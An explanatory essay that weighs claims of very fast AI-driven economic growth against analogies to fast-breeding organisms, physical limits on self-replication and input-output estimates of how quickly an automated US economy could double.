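# Using natural maxima and analogies to judge whether fast technological change is feasible

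## What a claim of fast technological change says

Most forecasts of economic growth extend a trend. This method doesn't work for forecasts of growth faster than any economy has ever reached, so people argue by comparison instead. They compare the forecast with how fast living things multiply, what physics allows a machine to do, the Industrial Revolution, and how rarely anything similar has happened. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made these arguments more prominent because estimates of its effect on growth differ by orders of magnitude.

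The economist Daron Acemoglu published one of the lowest estimates in 2024. As *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes him, AI would raise US output by 0.93% to 1.16% over ten years, or by 1.4% to 1.56% if it set off a large investment boom. That is about a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year. Other economists' estimates are higher. For AI's effect on productivity, *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) lists Aghion and Bunel at 0.68 to 1.3 points of extra growth a year and the bank Goldman Sachs at 1.5 points of extra growth in labour productivity. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) adapts Acemoglu's framework to newer data. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI can automate (19.9%) by the projected productivity gain on those tasks (175.1%, where Acemoglu had used 27%) and by labour's share of costs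 (57%), and gets about 20% over the decade. That is many times Acemoglu's figure, but still under two points a year.

Other writers make claims about how fast production could grow. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), Shulman, a researcher who has long worked on the consequences of advanced AI, discusses a world in which AI can do everything that the most productive people can. He argues that once machines do all the work, growth depends on how quickly they can make more machines. The interview's introduction suggests that a doubling every few months could be a conservative estimate. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reach similar speeds in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. They estimate that with today's physical technology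 and plentiful AI to direct it, the stock could double in about a year, and eventually in days or weeks.

Part of this gap comes from different premises. Acemoglu estimates the effect of what he considers realistic adoption over the next decade, whereas Shulman, Davidson and Hadshar suppose that machines can replace human labour entirely. But a gap remains when economists suppose something similar. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to imagine that by 2030 AI systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and do them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The economists forecast US growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 on that assumption. The median forecast for 2030 without it was 2.5%. So the disagreement is about what very capable AI would do to an economy as well as when it will arrive.

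### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that grows at a steady continuous rate *g* reaches the size Y(t) = Y(0) × e^(gt) after *t* years. It has doubled when e^(gt) = 2, so its doubling time is

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g.

Growth statistics usually give the percentage *r* by which this year's output exceeds last year's, which converts to *g* through g = ln(1 + r). The conversion hardly matters at low rates. At 3% a year, *g* is 0.0296 and output doubles in about 23 years, nearly the same answer as dividing 0.693 by 0.03. At 30% a year, *g* is 0.262 and output doubles in about 2.6 years, whereas dividing 0.693 by 0.30 gives 2.3.

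| Growth | Doubling time | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year | 28 years | 1.28 times |
| 3% a year | 23 years | 1.34 times |
| 3.5% a year | 20 years | 1.41 times |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 13.8 times |
| One doubling a year | 1 year | 1,024 times |
| Twelve doublings a year | 1 month | about 10^36 times |

The output doubling times in the economists' two forecasts thus differ by eight years. The bottom row comes from Shulman's remark that machinery doubling 12 times in a year increases 4,096-fold (2^12). He was illustrating the value of a one-year lead in robotics to a country that released self-copying machines in space, not forecasting world output.

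Monthly doubling could not continue for ten years, and very short doubling times can only describe a phase of growth. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the Earth could sustain about 10^14 humanoid robots, assuming that 5% of incoming sunlight powers them and that each uses 100 watts, as the human body does. At the time of their estimate, manufacturers had built fewer than 100,000. Growing from 100,000 to 10^14 is an increase by a factor of a billion, or about 30 doublings, which would take 30 years at one doubling a year or two and a half years at one a month.

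A large gain is also different from fast growth. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct human workers before robots take over physical work. They guess that better-run firms, better-guided workers and a larger manual workforce could together raise physical output about tenfold. But this would be a one-time gain of a little over three doublings, ending once people work about as efficiently as they can.

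In the opposite case, growth speeds itself up. If robot costs fall with experience as costs have fallen in the wider economy, then on Davidson and Hadshar's figures the growth rate of the robot stock doubles after every three doublings of the stock. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take 18 months in total, the next three take nine months, and the next three take four and a half. Those twelve doublings, the same 4,096-fold increase as in Shulman's example, take about five years and seven months, rather than the 12 years they would take at the initial pace. If the pattern continued, any number of doublings would fit within six years, so some limit has to break it before then. A forecast of "doubling in a year" is therefore incomplete unless the forecaster also says whether the pace will hold, rise or stop.

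### What is supposed to grow

Three common terms in this debate refer to different quantities. *Explosive growth* means growth in world economic output far above anything on record, and writers often set the threshold at 30% a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines it as growth about ten times as fast as today's, which is also roughly 30% a year.

An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in AI capability that happens because AI does the work of improving AI. An *industrial explosion* is the physical counterpart, in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect the intelligence explosion to begin first and run faster. A developer can train a new AI system in months and then run millions of copies, but a complex factory takes longer to build, and even with a perfect robot design, producing millions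 of robots would take years.

While robots are few compared with human workers, their number can double several times with little effect on the economy's total output. The estimate that the number of robots could double in about a year also relies on the strong assumption that all output goes back into making more machines, as one of the two authors explained in the LessWrong discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*. At present about 20% does, and people consume the rest. If that continued, each doubling would take about five years instead of one.

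### Possible, achievable, likely

Suppose Anna has ten minutes to catch a train, and the station is five kilometres away by bicycle. The answer to "Can she make it?" depends on which of three questions we mean.

She would have to average 30 kilometres an hour. That is possible in the sense that nothing in nature forbids it, and a single cyclist who has ridden that fast for ten minutes proves it, no matter who the cyclist was or what the bicycle cost. An actual case that shows something is possible is called an *existence proof*. Someone who wanted to deny that the speed is possible would need a fact about muscles or air resistance that rules it out for everybody.

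Whether Anna can do it with her own means is a separate question, which depends on her legs, her heavy bicycle and the four sets of traffic lights. The worst of these alone may settle it. A racing cyclist's record is hardly any help here, so it would be better to do a trial run or make a realistic estimate of the time each stretch of road takes.

She may still be unlikely to do it. Perhaps she dawdles over breakfast, or does not much mind taking the next train. The best evidence here is what happened on other mornings, and anything we know that makes today different.

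Anything likely is achievable, and anything achievable is possible, but neither inference works in reverse. Arguments for fast growth regularly treat evidence for one of these claims as support for another. Shulman argues that computers and robots could be as energy-efficient as brains and bodies "because it's been done", which is an existence proof and supports possibility. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a first doubling time of about a year, assuming present-day physical technology, abundant cheap AI labour and no delays caused by humans. This is a claim about what is achievable with those means, and it depends on how much equipment it takes to make equipment, how long a factory takes to build, and which input runs short first.

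A claim about how likely fast change is needs a probability and a date. Shulman thinks it more likely than not that a transition broadly like the one he describes will happen, or clearly begin, within 20 years, leaving aside exactly how fast the AI feedback would run. His probability therefore does not apply to 12 doublings in a year, or to any other particular speed. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at about one half, if someone develops AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study, reports that the economists surveyed gave the scenario of rapid AI progress a 14% chance and a more moderate one 47%. Those percentages are for what AI will be able to do by 2030, not for any rate of growth.

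Some of the apparent contradictions go away once we keep the three questions apart. An economist can expect 3.5% growth without denying that some arrangement of machines could double output in a year. Shulman's observation that nature contains faster things does not show that output will double that quickly.

### Five ways of arguing about an unprecedented speed

The five main arguments in this debate all appear in Shulman's interview, some of them as objections from the host, Rob Wiblin. The first is that insects can double their numbers within days, so a complex system that copies itself can grow that fast. The second uses physics and engineering to estimate a limit. A solar-powered factory cannot keep copying itself faster than its panels generate the energy used to make them, and similar calculations for machines and materials give a maximum growth rate for a whole economy. The third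 is that farming and then industry changed both how people lived and how quickly things changed, so a further acceleration would have precedents. The fourth, made by sceptics, relies on base rates, or how often an outcome has occurred in comparable cases: world output has never grown by anything like 30% a year, so the chance that it soon will must be small. The fifth appeals to what seems plausible, as when Wiblin said that the story "sounds completely whack".

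### Demonstrated speeds and speed ceilings

Limits on speed are easy to mislabel, because an upper bound on speed is a lower bound on doubling time, and vice versa. Davidson and Hadshar made a similar mistake in *The Industrial Explosion*. They observed that fruit flies double in days and rats in about six weeks, and wrote that days or weeks seemed a reasonable "upper bound on how fast robot doublings could become". A reader named Thomas commented that he had expected "lower bound", since there is no reason to think evolution found the fastest possible design, and nobody treats a cheetah's speed as the limit for a vehicle. One of the authors agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong description.

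If an animal population doubles in two days, the shortest possible doubling time is at most two days, which is an upper bound on a time. Equivalently, the highest possible speed is at least one doubling every two days, which is a lower bound on a speed. Another reader in the same discussion complained that the minimum doubling time was being underestimated, meaning that the speed was being overestimated.

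Two plainer terms avoid the problem. A *demonstrated speed* is one that some real system has reached. A *speed ceiling* is the fastest speed possible by any means. The ceiling is at least as high as every demonstrated speed, and may be higher. A *natural maximum* is the best performance found in nature, whether among living things or elsewhere. If that performance is a speed, it is a demonstrated speed. Treating it as a ceiling requires a separate argument that nothing could do better.

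A demonstrated speed also applies only to the system that reached it and the task it was doing. The author who gave up "upper bound" had good reason not to simply replace it with "lower bound". Fruit flies multiply quickly, but they make only fruit flies, and the machines in question would have to be able to rebuild an entire economy.

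## Fast-breeding organisms as proof that fast self-replication is possible

Living things use matter and energy to make working copies of themselves, and some do it very quickly. People who think automated industry could grow fast often start from this fact.

Davidson and Hadshar turned this into an estimate in Forethought's note of May 2025. They meant it for the last phase of an industrial explosion, after engineers have made machines very small and have come close to physical limits. It doesn't apply to the first robot factories. They expect small machines to win in the end because small things are faster to build. Bacteria copy themselves faster than larger organisms do, and a small object has more surface for its volume, so it can absorb more material per gram. Their argument has five steps:

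1. To rebuild an economy, self-copying machines must be able to produce, directly or through other machines, everything that a modern economy uses.
2. Some bacteria double within hours, but they may be too simple to get such a process started.
3. Fruit flies have brains and can act on what they sense, and in the best conditions a population of them doubles in days.
4. Fruit flies may still be too weak and too dim for the job. Rats are a more cautious comparison, and they can double in about six weeks.
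5. So machines at the limit of technology might double in days or weeks.

The paper suggests two ways such machines could do more than multiply. Something like an instinct could make them stop copying themselves under certain conditions and start building more complicated things, or AI systems could send them instructions.

The fruit-fly figure comes from a calculation and not from a count of real flies. According to a footnote in Forethought's note, a fly at 29°C takes seven days to grow from egg to adult and lives for about 40 days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day from the day she matures. One pair could thus become 202 adults in eight days, which is a doubling every 1.2 days. Later generations could keep up this pace. If half the eggs are female, each female adds 50 daughters a day between the ages of 7 and 40 days, and the steady daily growth rate *r* solves

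50 × (e^(−7r) + e^(−8r) + … + e^(−40r)) = 1.

The solution is about 0.66, which gives a doubling time of just over a day. The authors call this calculation naive because it assumes every egg survives. But if nine eggs in ten died, the doubling time would rise only to about 1.8 days. Doubling the week a fly needs to mature would lengthen it by about as much. The doubling time here therefore depends far more on how soon a copy can start copying than on how many copies each parent makes.

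The six weeks for rats come from an Indian school biology textbook.

Davidson and Hadshar also asked whether robots could improve this much within the billionfold growth that sunlight allows. In their cautious case, production must grow 100,000-fold to make doubling ten times faster, and the doubling time falls from a year to a few days. In their middle case, a thousandfold increase is enough, and the doubling time falls to a few hours. In their most aggressive case, it falls to less than a second. That last result is not believable, so this kind of extrapolation needs an outside check, which the breeding rates of fruit flies and rats provide.

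Shulman made a similar case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* in 2023, paying more attention to what the organisms live on. Some bacteria divide every 20 or 60 minutes, but only in ideal conditions and with abundant food that they did not make. He said an industrial system that had to build solar panels or burn fuel to create those conditions would be slower. His better example was cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight and can double in a day in the fastest cases. He said they have not become everyone's food because it is hard to keep conditions ideal, get nutrients to cells floating in water, and get the product out.

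Shulman cited fruit flies, which have hundreds of offspring within weeks, as evidence that biology can also manufacture computing hardware quickly, since each offspring has a brain. But he noted that a brain's connections form partly at random as it grows, no two brains are alike, and nobody can copy a file into one. A new brain therefore has to learn everything from the beginning, while a new chip can run the best existing AI system at once. Shulman did not base his own estimate for robots, a doubling time of months, on biology, but he used the organisms to argue that faster doubling might be possible.

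### What one organism can prove

After Thomas's remark about the cheetah, one author stopped calling the figure an "upper bound" and instead described it as an estimate that could be too high or too low. Engineers might outdo evolution and build machines that double faster than fruit flies. But machines able to rebuild an economy might have to be stronger and smarter than a fly, and might double more slowly.

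An existence proof shows only that the combination of properties found in the actual case is possible. Hummingbirds can hover and albatrosses can cross oceans, but that doesn't show that one bird could do both. Similarly, a fruit fly combines a brain with a doubling time of a day or two, but it can't follow instructions. Davidson and Hadshar concede in a footnote that a computer chip will run any software written in its machine code, while a fly's brain has no such code.

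The table lists organisms that appear in this debate, with the doubling times that the participants or their sources give.

| Organism | Doubling time in good conditions | Lives on |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest bacteria | 10 to 20 minutes | Ready-made food |
| Fastest cyanobacteria | About a day | Sunlight and dissolved nutrients |
| Fruit flies | One to two days | Ready-made food |
| Duckweed, a small floating plant | 1.3 to 4.5 days | Sunlight, air and dissolved nutrients |
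| Rats | About six weeks | Ready-made food |
| Humans | About 18 years | Ready-made food |

The figure for humans follows from Wiblin's remark, in Shulman's 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, that human populations grow by about 4% a year in very good conditions. Humans are the only organisms in the table that have built an industrial economy. So if the existence proof must be a replicator that can make everything an economy needs, the demonstrated doubling time is about 18 years rather than a few days.

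The claim that machines could combine a human's abilities with a fly's speed of reproduction needs a further argument that whatever makes complex organisms slow would not also slow complex machines. The 18 years humans take to grow up don't by themselves show that it would. To judge this, we need to know why organisms take as long as they do.

### Why organisms do not double faster

Bacteria are the easiest case, because biologists can count their parts. A cell builds its proteins with ribosomes, molecular machines that join amino acids into chains one at a time. Ribosomes themselves contain a great deal of protein, so before a cell can double its ribosomes, the existing ones must make all the protein for the new ones. If a ribosome contains *N* amino acids and adds *k* of them a second, it needs at least

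T = N / k

seconds to make the protein for one more ribosome. Mehta and Kondev (2025), in *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*, put *N* at about 7,400 and the fastest known *k* at about 20 a second. That gives 370 seconds, or a little over six minutes. At 16 a second it would take nearly eight. The fastest-growing bacterium on record, *Vibrio natriegens*, doubles in about ten minutes. It cannot be much faster while it depends on ribosomes like these.

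The protein must still assemble into a working ribosome. *Ribosome self-assembly leads to overlapping reproduction cycles and increases growth rate* (2018) puts this step at about six minutes, three times the common estimate, in bacteria that double every 21 minutes. Suppose making the protein and assembling it take six minutes each. If each ribosome started a new copy only after the last one had assembled, the number of ribosomes would double every 12 minutes, which is slower than *Vibrio natriegens* grows. But a ribosome can start on the next set of proteins while the last set is assembling. From the first completed copy onwards, the number of working ribosomes goes 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 at six-minute intervals, each number the sum of the two before it, and the doubling time falls to about 8.6 minutes. A factory could gain in the same way by starting the next machine before the last one is ready.

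A cell can't make only ribosomes, because it also needs membranes, enzymes and a way to take in food. If only a third of its new protein goes into ribosomes, doubling takes about three times as long, or some 18 minutes on Mehta and Kondev's numbers, close to the 20 minutes that the gut bacterium *E. coli* needs in rich food. Experiments support this reasoning. *Bridging energy and proteome allocation models allows prediction of the resource cost* reports that when biologists change the quality of a bacterium's food, its growth rate rises in a straight line with the share of ribosomes in its protein, except in slow-growing cells, which have more ribosomes than the line predicts.

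Faster ribosomes alone would not make bacteria grow much faster. In *Fundamental limits on the rate of bacterial growth* (2021), Belliveau, Chure and colleagues went through the main processes of an *E. coli* cell and estimated how much of each protein it needs to double on time, using measurements of about 4,000 proteins at 36 growth rates. They found that protein synthesis governs the growth rate, but the cells had little spare capacity in other processes, and the researchers concluded that specific processes do not limit growth on their own. A cell that made protein twice as fast would soon run short of something else. An industrial system with no spare capacity in any part would have the same problem.

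It is unclear how much of this limit comes from physics and how much from the machinery that life happens to use. Mehta and Kondev tried to derive the minimum doubling time from physical quantities such as the mass of the electron and the temperature. Their estimate starts from how often molecules can meet by diffusion, about two billion times a second for amino acids in a cell. It then multiplies this rate by the fraction of meetings energetic enough to start a reaction, which depends exponentially on the reaction's energy barrier. With a barrier of 0.4 electronvolts the minimum doubling time is about 10 seconds, with 0.5 it is 480 seconds, and with 1 it is 10^11 seconds, or over 3,000 years. Typical barriers lie roughly between 0.4 and 1.1 electronvolts, so the observed ten minutes fits the estimate, but almost any other doubling time would too. *Vibrio natriegens* therefore grows nearly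 as fast as cells built around ribosomes can, but we can't say with confidence that chemistry in general sets the limit at ten minutes or any other particular time.

Thermodynamics restricts speed even less. In 2013 the physicist Jeremy England derived a minimum for the heat that a self-replicator must release each time it copies itself. If copies appear at a rate *g* and fall apart again at a rate δ, then the heat *q* and the change in the system's internal entropy ΔS satisfy

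q / (k_B T) + ΔS / k_B ≥ ln(g / δ),

where *T* is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, so that k_B T is the typical energy of thermal motion. Speed enters only through a logarithm. Copying a thousand times faster, with everything else the same, raises the minimum by ln 1,000, or about seven units of k_B T. Breaking a single carbon–carbon bond takes more than a hundred units. For anything with billions of bonds, this bound rules out almost no speed that an engineer would care about.

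Most organisms don't get enough food to reproduce at anywhere near their fastest pace. The ammonia-eating microbes that Mehta and Kondev mention take anywhere from a day to several months to double, depending on conditions, and bacteria deep in the crust under the sea floor take years. They are slow because they need that long to collect enough energy for a copy. Even the fast growers can keep up their pace only briefly. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, and if it and its descendants kept doubling every 20 minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days.

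In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin raised the most obvious objection to the comparison, which is that populations of bigger and more complicated organisms take longer to double. His examples ran from cyanobacteria through simple plants, insects and mice to humans. He suggested that an economy, with its many materials and very complicated products, might need years rather than months to double.

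Size alone accounts for some of this trend. Kleiber's law, a rough empirical rule, says that an animal's energy use rises with about the three-quarters power of its body mass *M*. An animal that put a fixed share of its energy into new tissue would therefore need a time proportional to M / M^(3/4) = M^(1/4) to produce its own weight, so an animal 10,000 times as heavy would take ten times as long. A rat of 250 grams weighs about 250,000 times as much as a fruit fly of one milligram, so it should take about 22 times as long to double. Since the fly takes 1.2 to 1.8 days, the rule predicts four to six weeks for the rat, close to the textbook's figure of six weeks. For a person of 60 kilograms, the rule predicts about half a year. The actual figure is nearly 40 times as long, so size alone cannot explain why humans are so slow.

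Bodily complexity is not a good explanation either. A pig weighs about as much as a person and has much the same organs, yet a sow can raise ten piglets at a time, and they can breed before they are a year old.

Shulman accepted the trend and offered two explanations for it that would not apply to machines. The first is that a large wild animal spends much of its energy finding its next meal, so it cannot grow at full speed. Breeders who gave chickens unlimited food and selected them for growth produced birds that, at six weeks old, far outweigh a wild adult. The second is that humans need many years of education and practice, whereas developers can train an AI system on thousands of chips in parallel and then copy it in full.

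The explanation from learning is strong and accounts for the large gap between humans and other animals of their size. The chicken example is less convincing, because a chicken that reaches full weight in six weeks has grown but not reproduced. It could grow that fast because farmers ploughed fields, harvested grain and heated barns for it, so how fast the whole system can double also depends on the fields and barns. Shulman had noted a year earlier that somebody likewise has to set up ideal conditions for bacteria. In an industrial system, the mines, power stations and refineries have to double along with the robots.

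### From organisms to machines

The most serious objection to the analogy came from a reader in the LessWrong discussion, who argued that organisms multiply quickly because they eat parts that are already half finished. A rat gets its amino acids from its food, and a bacterium in broth absorbs them directly. The industrial equivalent would be a landscape littered with motors and circuit boards. Industry has to start from rock, which it must crush or melt, and break chemical bonds to extract the metal. The reader estimated that producing new biomass takes about one megajoule of energy per kilogram, while producing industrial equipment takes about 100.

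We can roughly check the biological half of this claim using Mehta and Kondev's estimate of how many new chemical bonds a microbe must form for each atom in its body. In a rich medium, which supplies amino acids, it's about one bond for every ten atoms. In a minimal medium, where the cell must make its own, it's about one per atom. Their formula then gives 3 × 10^-4 grams of new dry mass per joule in the rich medium and 3 × 10^-5 in the minimal one, or 3.3 and 33 megajoules per kilogram. The typical measured value is about ten megajoules per kilogram. So growth on ready-made food does take about ten times less energy, as the reader supposed. But a bacterium that makes its own amino acids uses around a third of the energy the reader estimated for industry, not a hundredth. If these figures are roughly right, the difference between bacteria and industry depends more on what the bacteria eat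 than on the fact that they are alive.

Machines could also try the easier route of feeding on living matter. By one estimate, the biosphere contains about a trillion tonnes of it. Everything humans have built weighs about the same, so the machines would use up all the biomass in doubling the built world once. After that they would have to extract carbon from air and seawater, at tens of megajoules per kilogram, and go back to rock for everything else.

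One of the authors replied that plants multiply fast without eating ready-made food. Duckweed makes its own tissue from light, carbon dioxide and water, and it doubles in days. The reader then cited measured doubling times of 1.34 to 4.54 days and explained why duckweed grows so fast. The plant consists of one or a few small fronds floating on water. It grows no trunk, branches or roots that extend through soil to collect minerals, and nearly all its cells either catch light or absorb nutrients. It also gets every element it needs as a gas or in solution, so it never has to separate a metal from an ore. Duckweed therefore refutes the claim that fast replicators need food made by others, but the objection about ores remains.

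One reader thought that solar power sets a hard limit on the speed of self-replication. A solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy used to make it (its energy payback time), so a solar-powered factory could not copy itself in less than a year. Another reader answered that this limit holds for current panels but is not required by any law of physics, since duckweed also runs on sunlight and doubles in days.

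Simple arithmetic shows that the reply is correct. Suppose that sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre and that a plant captures 5% of it. In two days it collects 1.7 megajoules per square metre. If making plant tissue takes about as much energy as making a bacterium in a minimal medium, 33 megajoules per kilogram, that is enough for roughly 50 grams of dry matter. A single layer of duckweed weighs no more than that, so it can double in two days. A glass-covered solar panel weighs around ten kilograms per square metre. It converts sunlight more efficiently than duckweed, but it also requires far more material. Solar equipment would have to be extremely thin to double as fast as duckweed. The reader who had proposed the limit agreed that the energy payback time could probably fall a great deal, but expected wind to stop it from falling further, because a panel too flimsy to survive a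 storm is of no use on Earth.

Crowding is a difficulty that the fastest organisms avoid by living in water or spreading over its surface. Suppose that tiny replicators pile up into a compact heap of mass *M*. Each of them needs material and gives off heat, and both have to pass through the surface of the heap, which grows only as M^(2/3). Once the surface is the constraint,

dM/dt = c × M^(2/3),

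and exponential growth is over. The radius of the heap now increases at a steady pace, and each doubling takes about 26% longer than the one before it. The size of the individual replicators doesn't appear in the equation. A heap of microscopic machines therefore cools no better than a solid block of the same size that gives off the same heat. This weakens Davidson and Hadshar's argument that smaller machines can always work faster because they have more surface for their volume.

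The reader who raised this point concluded that the shape of the whole system matters more than the size of its units. Large machines can also spread out flat, as industry already does. Everything humans have built would weigh about two kilograms per square metre if spread evenly over the Earth, so there is still room. But spreading out takes time. Another reader remarked that the territory of a population expanding from one place grows at most with the square or cube of time, which eventually falls behind exponential growth. Machines that double every two days would have to travel, or ship their parts, further with every doubling.

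One proposal in the discussion is for "biorobots", fly-like creatures with artificially designed DNA that would multiply as fast as insects and then merge, through something like metamorphosis, into large working animals. A thousand of these flies would weigh one gram. Growing from one gram to ten billion robots of 100 kilograms each, or 10^15 grams in total, would take about 50 doublings, or 100 days at two days per doubling. The last doubling alone would require at least half a billion tonnes of food and water within two days.

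One co-author of the note doubted that the biology would work, because metamorphosis rebuilds a single animal and turning millions of insects into one larger creature would be a big jump from that. The co-author also found it unclear how such creatures would take instructions or adapt to an economy's daily needs. Another reader thought that only an AI far beyond human understanding of biology could design them, and that once such an AI existed, nobody would still be asking how fast industry can grow. The co-author still saw some chance that advanced small-scale biotechnology would arrive before self-copying robots.

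## Speed limits calculated from physics and production data

An engineer can estimate how fast machines might build more of themselves without comparing them to flies or rats. The engineer can calculate the maximum rate from the steel, energy and machine time needed to build each machine, and how much of each it produces per year once it is running. The result holds only for the production methods it assumes, so calculations that assume different methods can give very different speeds without contradicting each other.

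### A two-sector economy

A hypothetical economy has no human workers and makes only steel and machines. A machine in a steel mill produces 40 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in a workshop builds two new machines a year, and each new machine contains 20 tonnes of steel. Nothing wears out, and all output goes into further production.

A new machine therefore takes half a year of one machine's time in the mill and half a year of another's in the workshop, which makes one machine-year. The growth rate is

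g = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 1 a year,

and the stock of machines doubles every 0.69 years, or a little over eight months. It takes less than a year because new machines start work as soon as they are finished.

The economy can grow at 1 a year only if half the machines are in mills and half in workshops. If only 10 out of 100 machines were in mills, they would make 400 tonnes of steel a year, enough for 20 new machines. The economy would at first grow at 20% a year, with most of the workshops idle, and faster workshops would not raise that rate. Even with the best mix, workshops that took no time at all would raise the growth rate only to 1 / 0.5 = 2 a year, because a machine in a mill would still take half a year to make the steel for one new machine. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, the growth rate would fall from 1 to 0.9.

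The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the maximum for any number of goods. The *Von Neumann growth rate* is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output and its production methods stay fixed. Let *x* be the list of what each sector produces in a year. Then

x = A x + D x + g B x.

The table of numbers *A* gives the materials each sector uses up per unit of output, *B* gives the equipment it must hold per unit of yearly output, and *D* gives the part of that equipment that wears out each year. All output thus goes into materials, replacement or expansion. In the example without wear, the two equations are

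steel = 20 × machines,
machines = g × (steel / 40 + machines / 2),

and putting the first into the second gives *g* = 1 again. With hundreds of sectors, a computer looks for the largest *g* that all of them can sustain together, and for the mix of sectors that achieves it.

### An automated American economy

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, did this for the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The calculation relies on input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder's shorter summary, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the country would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

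Binder combined the 2017 tables for 398 sectors with data on how much equipment each sector holds, how fast it wears out and how many hours a week factories run. The calculation assumes that AI and robots do all the work and that no other technology improves. If their labour were free and factories ran day and night, stopping only for maintenance, tool changes and cooling, the economy could grow at 0.85 a year. Including the cost of robots and computers lowers this to 0.79, at which the economy would double in ten and a half months. If factories kept their current hours, the rate would be 0.56 and the economy would double in about 15 months.

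Robots make little difference to the result because they pay for themselves quickly. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. The mills, machine tools and buildings that have to expand along with the robots take far longer. But Binder overstates the point in the summary by claiming that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. In the detailed results, making both ten times as expensive cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and raises the doubling time to a year and a half.

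In an economy growing this fast, machinery would make up 17% of output instead of today's 1%, and construction nearly 20% instead of under 5%. The United States is like the economy in the two-sector example that has its machines in the wrong places, and Binder estimates in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that rearranging them would take several years. The figure of 0.79 measures physical output. Binder did not try to convert it into GDP because prices would change drastically once machines made everything.

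In Forethought's note, Davidson and Hadshar used a shortcut to reach their own estimate of about a year. American manufacturing adds value each year equal to roughly half its capital stock, so it would take about two years to reproduce itself. They shortened this time because automated factories could run at night and AI could manage them better. They credit Binder and another researcher, Constantin Arnscheidt, with suggesting the approach, so the agreement between the two estimates isn't independent confirmation. In theoretical work, the economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone, so that machines can replicate themselves, would raise growth dramatically. This supports the general idea but doesn't establish any particular doubling time.

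Data for a broad sector can also hide a shortage of one product. One reader of Binder's work expected the most advanced computer chips to be the main obstacle, because chip factories are very complicated and take years to build. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that an economy can make up for long building times by starting more factories. But Binder had not investigated chips in detail and accepted that the tables might hide such a bottleneck. In the tables, a dollar of electronics counts as the same product whichever factory made it, so checking the reader's concern requires separate evidence about chip production.

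### Ores, oil and construction time

Fast growth uses up the best deposits first. Mining companies then have to dig deeper and process more rock, which takes more equipment per tonne of metal. This is clearest for copper. Ore mined today contains about 0.5% copper, and nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling everything made of copper would mean mining about as much as people have ever mined. Binder estimates that this would lower the copper content of the ore to 0.37%. Each tonne of copper would then require about 1.35 times as much rock, and proportionally more equipment.

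If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77, because mining is a small part of the economy. If oil and gas extraction needed ten times as much, the rate would fall to 0.41. People have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and Binder estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest.

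Coal is plentiful, but burning it on this scale would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy that ran on solar power and batteries could grow at 0.45 a year at the costs expected for 2030, doubling in about 18 months. One that ran on nuclear power could grow at 0.50 a year, doubling in about 17 months. The solar figure is too favourable because it includes only four hours of storage. Binder agreed with a reader who objected that this would not provide reliable electricity.

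Construction time reduces the growth rate in a different way. Suppose that capital produces new capital at a rate *k*, but each new unit starts working only after a delay *τ*. As the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains, steady growth then has to satisfy

g = k × e^(−gτ).

The exponential appears because the economy was smaller when it began building the capital that starts work today. With *k* = 1 a year, a six-month delay reduces growth from 1 to 0.70, and a one-year delay reduces it to 0.57. Better machines can't fully make up for this, because delays matter more the faster an economy grows. If machines were ten times as productive and the delay was still a year, growth would rise from 0.57 to 1.75, only about three times as fast.

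In the American calculation, the delays are short enough that most of the growth remains. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, although most factories take one to two years. Materials arrive gradually during construction, so on average they are tied up for about half the building time. The following table shows how the growth rate falls as Binder adds each cost, with factories running day and night.

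| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Twice the equipment for mining and fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Average delays of one month for equipment and six for buildings | 0.59 | 14 months |

These speed limits apply only to an economy that keeps using the methods of 2017. Anyone who thinks growth could be faster has to name a better method, and anyone who thinks it must be much slower has to find a cost that the tables leave out or dispute that machines could do all the work.

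### Older and cheaper methods

American factories developed their methods when workers were expensive and borrowing was cheap. Different methods would suit an economy with abundant robot labour and very high returns on capital. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimated how much such an economy could gain without inventing anything.

Some of the gain comes from dropping what companies need only because they employ people, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll systems. This raises the rate to 0.88 with construction delays included. Cheaper machines with shorter lives would also help. A machine that lasts 30 years makes sense if the economy grows slowly, but if output doubles every year, the machine will be a negligible part of the capital stock for nearly all its life. A flimsier machine that ties up less steel is then a better choice.

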